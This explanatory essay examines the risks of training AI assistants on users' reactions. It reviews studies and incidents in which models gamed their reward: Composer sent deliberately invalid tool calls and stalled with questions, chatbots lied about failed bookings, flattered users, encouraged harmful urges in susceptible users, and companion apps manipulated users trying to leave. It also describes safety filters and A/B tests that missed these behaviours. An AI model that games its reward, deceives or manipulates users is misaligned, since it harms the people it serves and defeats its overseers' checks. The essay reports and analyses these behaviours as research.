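During training, 80% of the attempts that the agent learned from were failures. In one run, it had completed 17% of its tasks in the first five days, so approved attempts were hardly better than its ordinary work. These are the results for the larger model after 30 days, with three runs per judge:

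| Share of tasks completed | Airline | Retail | Telecom (never practiced) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from true outcomes | 28% → 35% | 11% → 6% | 32% → 10% |
| Learning from reactions | 25% → 2% | 11% → 3% | 33% → 8% |

The airline results are the clearest evidence against learning from reactions. Performance on telecom tasks fell with either judge. About three-quarters of the correct lessons came from airline tasks, which were easier for the agent, so the training may have narrowed its skills.

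Abstaining doesn't help here because the reactions are clear. One customer asked the agent to cancel all their flights. The agent failed to do so, but the customer replied, "C'est parfait. Merci pour votre aide." Version 3 scored this 100 with 99% confidence. It interpreted the customer's reaction correctly, so even a perfect classifier would make the same mistake.

### How strong the evidence is

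Across 97 two-week WebShop runs, those with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to end with lower scores (correlation −0.81). The correlation weakens to −0.61 when the runs judged by true outcomes are left out. It is also partly circular, because an agent that has collapsed can produce only failures.

The first night is a better test because all runs start at about the same level. In seven of the 20 runs with a reader, the agent learned from at least one failure that night. Six of those seven runs ended at 3 or below, compared with none of the other 13.

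Kongsilp is the study's only author. All the models were small, all the users were simulated, and most comparisons rest on three to five runs. Version 3's success with the WebShop user is not an independent test, because Kongsilp also designed that user and version 3's labeling guide includes an example almost identical to the message giving up on the loafers. Larger models might judge their own work better. But using a larger model to read the messages is not enough to solve the politeness problem, since Qwen3-32B mistook about half of the sarcastic and politely unhappy messages it had written itself for approval.

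### Asking after the consequences

If users don't yet know the result, developers can ask them later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested an easier substitute, hindsight simulation, in which the judge sees simulated consequences before giving feedback.

The chatbots helped customers choose among three products. Each customer needed one feature, such as 8K resolution on a television, and wanted the lowest price. Only the chatbot could see a table of features. Llama 3.1 70B played the customer, talked to the chatbots of two stores, decided what to buy and judged which store had served it better. One set of chatbots was trained on judgments made right after the conversations, and the other on judgments made after Llama learned whether the product it had chosen had the required feature. Each set of training data contained 10,000 comparisons.

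The team scored each purchase by its value to the customer. Buying nothing counted as 0 and buying a product without the required feature as −1. For a suitable product, the value was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. With immediate feedback, one small model earned almost perfect ratings (0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1), but the average value of the purchases fell to −0.71. It had learned to claim features that the products lacked. With hindsight, its ratings were lower (0.41), but the average value was 0.18.

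The team then tested chatbots built on another small model with 200 people, who played customers themselves:

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Right after the chat, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, so their immediate ratings could not have identified the better one. The study lasted about five minutes and nobody spent their own money, so real customers might be more careful.

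Hindsight works because a customer who gives feedback immediately has to predict how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that prediction but not a simulation that ignores its claims. The simulation therefore doesn't need to be very accurate. When the small model simulated the outcomes itself, the average value was still 0.12.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) proves a related result for people who see only part of what happened. If the policy that maximizes their approval is not the best one, it must do more than the best policy does to exaggerate its results or to justify its work. A simulated assistant that learned to lie about bookings is an example of exaggeration.

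The feedback must also come late enough to reflect the answer's consequences. With a discount factor γ, feedback given after N steps leaves out at most a share γ^(N+1) of the largest possible difference between two policies. With γ at 0.9, that is 31% after 10 steps and less than 0.5% after 50. A customer can check a television's resolution on the first day, but the programmer may take a month to notice that his file is missing.

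Hindsight also reveals only the consequences that the simulation includes. In one case, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The hindsight-trained chatbot recommended one for $950 and didn't mention a suitable one for $770. The customer learned that the racks were adjustable, but not that a cheaper model would also have met the requirement.

Generating the comparisons took more than two days and required four GPUs to run the simulated customer. Training took another day or two. A company could manage this, but it takes much more time and computing than scoring the next message. The simulation also needs facts to work from, such as a table of features, and no such table exists for advice about changing jobs.

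Asking real people later is harder. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension that asks users to rate a chatbot conversation, then asks again when they open an email that seems related to it. Over two weeks, eight people had 182 such conversations but gave second ratings for only 71, on average 44 hours after the first. They changed their rating of trust in 40 cases, lowering it in 32. Relying on ChatGPT, one participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned that it had been repealed.

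The evidence for a drop in trust is borderline (p = 0.045), and the researchers tested five ratings. One participant said the repeated questions themselves had made them more critical. The extension has to monitor users' conversations and email, although it shares browsing history only with their permission.

### Checking the result directly

In Liang's shop, a developer could have checked the chatbot's claims against the table of features without asking a customer. This kind of check works wherever the result leaves a record, such as a database entry, a program that passes its tests or a math answer.

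Even partial access to the record helps a judge spot failures. In Bodhwani's full set of about 3,700 conversations, 40% of the tasks had failed. The failure rate was 33% among conversations approved by a language model that saw only the chat, and 20% among those approved by one that also saw the task and the agent's actions. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) reports a similar effect for agents that use websites. Of 800 failed attempts, 56% looked finished when the agent delivered them, but only 27% still looked finished after a check of the website itself.

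A direct check can miss what the user wanted. In one of the benchmark's cases, a simulated shopper asked for a simple dinner from a store's special offers. The agent's suggestions met three of four criteria, but the shopper rated them 2 out of 5 and complained about getting a list of options.

A user's reaction is useful for judging how well an answer suits them, provided a separate check shows the answer is correct. Kongsilp recommends trusting a user's verdict only when the user can check the result. Developers can sometimes make this check possible. For example, if an assistant lists the files it is about to delete, a programmer can object before they are gone, and his thanks afterward will be better evidence that the assistant did the job well.

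## What happens when a model is trained to please

If the first five premises hold for an assistant, its users' thanks are sincere and go mostly to good replies. But training the assistant to earn more thanks changes its replies, and some of the new ones may earn thanks without being good. Records from before the training can't rule this out, because they contain few such replies. The sixth premise, that a reaction remains a good guide after it becomes the reward, therefore needs its own evidence.

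### How a small bonus grows

The KL penalty keeps a policy near the model it started as. For a given reward and penalty weight β, the best policy is:

best probability of a reply = starting probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Z makes the probabilities of all possible replies to a request add up to 1. It is the same for every reply to that request, so it cancels when we compare two replies. Their odds change by a factor of exp(difference in reward / β). In the earlier tutoring example, the answer and the hint started at even odds, and the answer's reward was higher by 1. With β at 0.5, the odds became e² to 1, so the model gave the answer 88% of the time.

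Now suppose an assistant flatters the user in 5% of its replies, and flattering replies earn 0.2 more on average than plain ones:

| Penalty weight β | Odds of flattery multiplied by | Share of flattering replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 6% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 28% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 74% |
| 0.02 | 22,000 | 99.9% |

The bonus is the same in every row, but halving β squares the factor, so the share rises steeply once the penalty is weak.

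Repeated training can have the same effect. If a developer retrains the assistant ten times on fresh reactions and measures the penalty from the latest version each time, the factors multiply. Ten rounds with β at 1 then lead to the same 28% as one round with β at 0.1.

Choosing β carefully doesn't solve the problem. If a clearer explanation also earns an extra 0.2 in reward, its probability rises by exactly the same factor as the flattery's, so a penalty strong enough to limit flattery also limits the improvement in explanations. Real training may also stop well short of the best policy, and the assistant would then both flatter and improve less than the table suggests.

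### Why a few susceptible users are enough

The formula applies separately to each context, and the context often contains clues about the user. These clues may come from the wording of a message, earlier turns or the assistant's notes about the user.

Suppose 1% of an assistant's replies encourage a user's harmful plan. These replies get a reward of 1 from the 2% of users who like them and −1 from the other 98%. All other replies get 0, and β is 0.2. If the assistant can't tell the two groups apart, encouragement gets an average reward of −0.96 and almost disappears. If it can tell them apart, encouragement becomes even rarer with the 98%, but rises from 1% to 60% of replies to the 2% who like it.

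That last figure does not depend on how many users are susceptible. It would still be 60% if only one user in 10,000 were, although training would need more data to find the pattern. A developer who monitors the average would barely notice the change, because the share of encouraging replies across all users rises only from 1% to about 1.2%.

### Training on simulated thumbs

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that training can produce this kind of targeting. They started with a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters that already had safety training, and repeated the following steps until its ratings stopped rising:

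1. The model talks to simulated users.
2. A language model playing the user rates the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. Training makes replies from the first group more probable and replies from the second less probable.

For the last step they used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single replies marked good or bad and so doesn't need preference pairs. The experiment had four settings:

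| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Struggles with an urge, such as drinking or stealing | Encourage the urge |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Claim success, or talk the user out of the booking |
| Advice | Wonders whether to try something harmful, such as gambling | Leave out the risks |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals an opinion | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

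The starting model behaved well except in some of the advice conversations. But harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training went on. The researchers saw the same pattern with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

In these runs, every simulated user rewarded the harmful replies. That is especially unrealistic for therapy, where many people would prefer honest advice, so the team made only some users in that setting susceptible and had the rest reward good advice. When 2% of users were susceptible, the model still learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Each conversation included a short user profile, which implied that susceptible users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the model also learned to target them when the profiles lacked this hint.

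The team also let a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. In that reasoning, the model almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often it also described manipulating the user for the user's own benefit. A developer who reads such reasoning might find the manipulation, but can't count on the reasoning to prevent it.

### Safety data, judges and tests

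One of the two defenses Williams and colleagues tried was to mix standard safety examples into each round of training. This did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. A likely reason is that such examples give little guidance on how to treat a gullible user who wants encouragement.

They also had GPT-4o-mini check the conversations and discard harmful ones before training. They tried a general instruction, a set of written principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that turned flagged conversations into thumbs-down examples. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

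The judge had more trouble recognizing that behavior as harmful. In the therapy and political settings, it did recognize most of the harmful conversations. The model still learned to be harmful from the borderline ones that remained, because removing the worst examples doesn't change which behavior the reward favors in the rest.

Tests after training were not much more reliable. The harmful models often scored about the same as the original on public tests of toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests). When only 2% of users were susceptible, the differences disappeared. Adding safety data improved the scores but did not remove the harm in the therapy setting, so a developer could have wrongly concluded that the defense had worked. The researchers recommend checking replies to the kinds of conversation used in training, where a judge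 could at least spot the more obvious harm.

The researchers acknowledge that parts of the simulation are unrealistic. The booking tool always fails, and in the advice setting, users who take the harmful action then have a good experience and rate the chatbot more highly. The experiment shows that such behavior can emerge but doesn't measure how often it would. It involved no real users because repeatedly deploying harmful models would be costly and ethically doubtful. As supporting evidence, the researchers cite an experiment from the same year by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people who evaluated their answers.

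### Whether real people reward flattery

The result matters in practice only if some real people reward replies that are bad for them, and ratings of Anthropic's chatbot suggest that they do. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, moral judgments or actions. In some, the chatbot agreed that the user was the target of a conspiracy. In others, it wrote entire messages to the user's partner, which the user seemed to send unchanged. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

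The team then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with a moderate or severe risk had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings were also above average when users had visibly adopted a false belief, but well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's words in ways they seemed to regret. Users who now hold a false belief have no reason to report a problem, unlike those who regret sending a message.

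These comparisons don't show how the same users would have rated a more careful reply, and people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't. The researchers also used one of Anthropic's reward models, trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies, to choose among up to 32 drafts for each of 360 invented prompts. The share of distorting replies changed little. Training on that reward model would probably have neither created the problem nor corrected it.

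In an experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with one of two chatbots, one instructed to treat the person's behavior as justified and the other as unjustified. Those who talked to the agreeable chatbot rated its replies 9% higher in quality and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. They were also more convinced that they had been right and less willing to make amends.

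The two groups described their chatbot as objective or fair about equally often, so the flattery was apparently hard to notice. Neither chatbot was neutral, so some of the difference between the groups may reflect how unpleasant it is to hear that your behavior was unacceptable. In a later version published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with 2,405 people, in which sycophantic replies again made people less willing to repair the conflict.

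*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) had 500 people hold short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot. When they chose one to continue with, 54.6% picked the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it were more likely than the others to say that their choice understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. A reward based on these choices would therefore favor making users feel understood over giving them useful advice.

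A more recent experiment suggests a limit to this preference. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and had 200 people discuss policy questions with one version each, such as whether a four-day workweek should be standard. Separately, they measured how often each version still gave the right answer to factual questions after a simulated user had repeatedly argued for a wrong one. The last column shows how much more satisfied people were than with the accuracy-first version, on a five-point scale:

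| Instructions | Right answers under pressure | Difference in satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 81.9% | – |
| None | 59.6% | +0.64 |
| Be supportive and gentle | 44.7% | +0.47 |
| Agree, even against the facts | 8.7% | +0.52 |

People were less satisfied with the accurate version and found it less respectful, although it was instructed to stay polite. But extra flattery didn't raise ratings above those of the ordinary model, which already agreed with users often. If two kinds of reply earn the same reward, training won't favor either. Training on ratings like these would therefore push an accurate model toward ordinary levels of agreement, but not all the way to constant agreement. It also wouldn't make a constantly agreeing model agree less.

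These are averages, so a small group of users who reward much more flattery could still produce the effect that Williams and colleagues found. Naveed and Fain also couldn't separate agreement from warmth, because their instructions changed both. If people mainly disliked the accurate version's tone, a developer could make it friendlier without making it less accurate. Naveed and Fain also measured accuracy and satisfaction in different conversations, so their results don't show that anyone knowingly preferred a wrong answer.

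### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update days later because the chatbot had become too eager to please. It flattered people and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company thinks this happened. OpenAI trains its models with several rewards, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the thumbs ratings probably made the shift worse.

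The flattery example shows how a modest change in weights could do this. Suppose users' thumbs ratings add 0.2 to the reward for flattery, while the primary reward subtracts 0.3. Flattery then loses 0.1 overall, and with β at 0.05 its share falls from 5% to 0.7%. If the developer halves the weight of the primary reward, flattery gains 0.05 overall and its share rises to 12.5%.

Mixing rewards therefore protects only against behavior that another reward penalizes strongly enough. Capping the weight given to users' reactions has the same limit. In this example, with the primary reward at full strength, flattery raises the total reward only when the weight on thumbs exceeds 1.5. But if no other reward penalizes a harmful behavior that users rate highly, even a small weight on thumbs encourages it.

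OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The explanation doesn't compare the update with a version trained without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it can't show how much the ratings contributed.

OpenAI's account is clearer about why testing failed. The company's automated tests of the new model generally looked good. It then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided to trust the automated and A/B test results and completed the release on April 25. By April 27, it had recognized the problem. It changed the model's instructions that night and began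 restoring the previous version the next day.

The A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between replies, and patterns of use, so it missed much of what the new reward missed. If flattery earns more thumbs-up, a test that counts them will show an improvement. The testers' unease was valuable because it didn't depend on what users had clicked.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block a release over problems with the model's behavior, even when A/B tests look good. A sycophancy test would probably have caught this update, since the flattery was obvious enough that the company recognized it within days. The test would be less likely to catch a model that behaves well with most people and manipulates a few, unless it included conversations with people like those few.

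### From thumbs to inferred emotion

The GPT-4o update used thumbs-up ratings, which are explicit feedback rather than inferred emotion, but training on inferred emotion can cause the same problem. Users judged the replies right after reading them, and replies that agreed with them felt better. A user who likes being flattered may click a thumbs-up, write "thank you so much!" or do both, and any reward that counts these reactions would favor flattery.

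Training on inferred emotion could strengthen a model's tendency to please users more than training on thumbs does. Google's data showed that inferred emotion is available for far more replies than thumbs are. A positive signal is also easier to get, because a model can prompt polite thanks by offering good wishes, as one of the MIT chatbots did, without persuading anyone to click a button. A model can also exploit the timing of users' reactions, as Meta's chatbot did with its goodbyes.

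On the other hand, written reactions can contain objections that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating can't capture. Someone who finds an assistant too flattering may never click thumbs-down but may write "stop telling me everything is brilliant". A sentiment score would count that message against the reply, and a method that learns from the words could learn what to change. This helps only with users who notice the flattery, and most participants in Cheng's experiment apparently didn't.

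The GPT-4o case is therefore good evidence of which way a reward based on emotion would push a model, but not of how far, because OpenAI didn't publish the weight it gave to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings or measure their effect separately.

### Coding with live users

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its coding model Composer on live users' reactions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described the process in a March 2026 post, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The company collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, converts their responses into rewards and updates the model's weights. Before releasing the new version, it runs automated tests to check that nothing important has become worse. A full cycle takes about five hours.

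The speed lets Composer learn almost entirely from reactions to its latest version, whereas the MIT chatbots learned from old conversations. Users can therefore reject a bad habit soon after it appears. Jackson and colleagues say older data would increase the risk of pushing a behavior beyond the point where it helps.

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the share of its edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Whether users keep an edit is better evidence than the tone of their messages, because programmers usually remove code that doesn't work. The new version also responded about 10% faster, which may account for some of the drop in complaints.

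Composer also learned to exploit the reward. It reads files and runs programs by sending commands called tool calls. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to send invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples earned no negative reward.

Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1 and a discarded attempt counts as 0. If Composer has a 30% chance of success, a real attempt earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, so it does better by making a broken call, which is discarded. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. The problem resembles that of the silent users discussed earlier, except that the model could influence which of its attempts were scored.

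In the other exploit, Composer avoided risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because part of its reward came from the edits it made. This was harder to recognize, since asking is often the right response to a vague request. But Cursor's reward never penalized further questions, and without a correction the amount of editing would have fallen sharply. The company noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

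In both exploits, Composer learned to avoid situations that might displease users rather than to please them. A reward based on frustration would also encourage this. A tutor, for example, could avoid frustrating students by never setting a problem they might get wrong.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder with live users than in a simulation because people trying to get work done don't put up with it. They write that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it produces a better model by definition. This argument is fair for broken commands and missing edits, which get in a programmer's way, but much weaker for flattery, because a flattered user may be satisfied. Cursor could also monitor the number of edits, while a chatbot used for personal advice has no comparable measure.

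### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

Companion apps, which offer AI friends and romantic partners, have a commercial reason to keep people talking. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested what happens when a user tries to leave. They had GPT-4o play the user in 200 short conversations on each of six apps and say goodbye after four exchanges.

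On five of the apps, the companion responded manipulatively in 37.4% of cases on average. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. It was zero on the sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being. Some manipulative replies implied that the user was leaving too soon or hurting the companion's feelings, and others hinted that the companion had a secret or a selfie to share. In role-play, some companions physically stopped the user from leaving.

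The researchers then tested whether these replies work. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and said goodbye. Each person then received one of six replies and could leave or continue. In another, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Intent to quit the app |
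|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| It has one more thing to say | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| It grabs the user's arm | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
| It demands an answer first | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| It asks whether the user is leaving already | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| It says it exists only for the user | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |

Every manipulative reply kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral one, and the most effective produced up to 14 times more messages by the researchers' count. When the companion hinted that it had something more to say, people stayed out of curiosity. Anger explained part of the increase for all five manipulative replies, as some people wrote back to object. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the increase. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people kept writing. In about three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave,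 and many people were simply being polite.

An engagement reward would count all of this as success. A sentiment reward would be better at discouraging the companion from grabbing the user's arm, because a third of the people who answered that tactic reacted negatively. But it would probably miss the most effective tactic, the hint, because only 4% of those who answered it reacted negatively and most wrote something like "sure, what is it?" Adding a sentiment reward to an engagement reward could therefore replace crude manipulation with a subtler kind.

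The study doesn't show how the apps' models came to respond this way. De Freitas and colleagues list training, developers' instructions and side effects of fine-tuning as possibilities. The chatbots may also imitate clingy characters in fiction, especially on apps where users create the characters. Chai Research had published its method of training chatbots for engagement two years earlier, yet its app had the lowest rate of such replies among the five apps. Training for engagement may still encourage them, but the differences between apps are not evidence that it did.

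### Waiting for lasting satisfaction

If immediate reactions can be misleading, developers could instead reward satisfaction over a longer period. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published after the GPT-4o update, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It doesn't specify how OpenAI would measure this.

The companion experiments suggest that delaying the reward would help with some kinds of manipulation. People said they would be much more likely to quit an app whose companion grabbed them or claimed to exist only for them. A reward based on whether users return next month would probably discourage those replies, although people's stated intentions are only rough evidence of what they will do. But hinting that the companion had one more thing to say kept people longest without making them more likely to want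 to quit, so the same reward would not discourage it.

Flattery could even score well on this measure, since people in Cheng's experiment said they were more likely to return to the sycophantic chatbot. A long-term reward needs to measure whether people are better off, for example by asking them later how a decision turned out. Even this would miss the harm to people who came to believe something false and still believe it.

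OpenAI has also said that it doesn't try to maximize the time people spend with ChatGPT. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI says they are no longer optimizing ChatGPT to keep you chatting* quotes the company as wanting people to use ChatGPT only when it is helpful. But the company's stated priorities include user satisfaction, which is the kind of measure that misled it in April 2025.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a related commitment in the Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave. OpenAI intends to optimize replies for the user's benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This wording allows the company to reward time that it considers beneficial, so the commitment depends on how OpenAI distinguishes beneficial time from non-beneficial time. Outsiders also can't verify the company's training aims from ChatGPT's replies alone.
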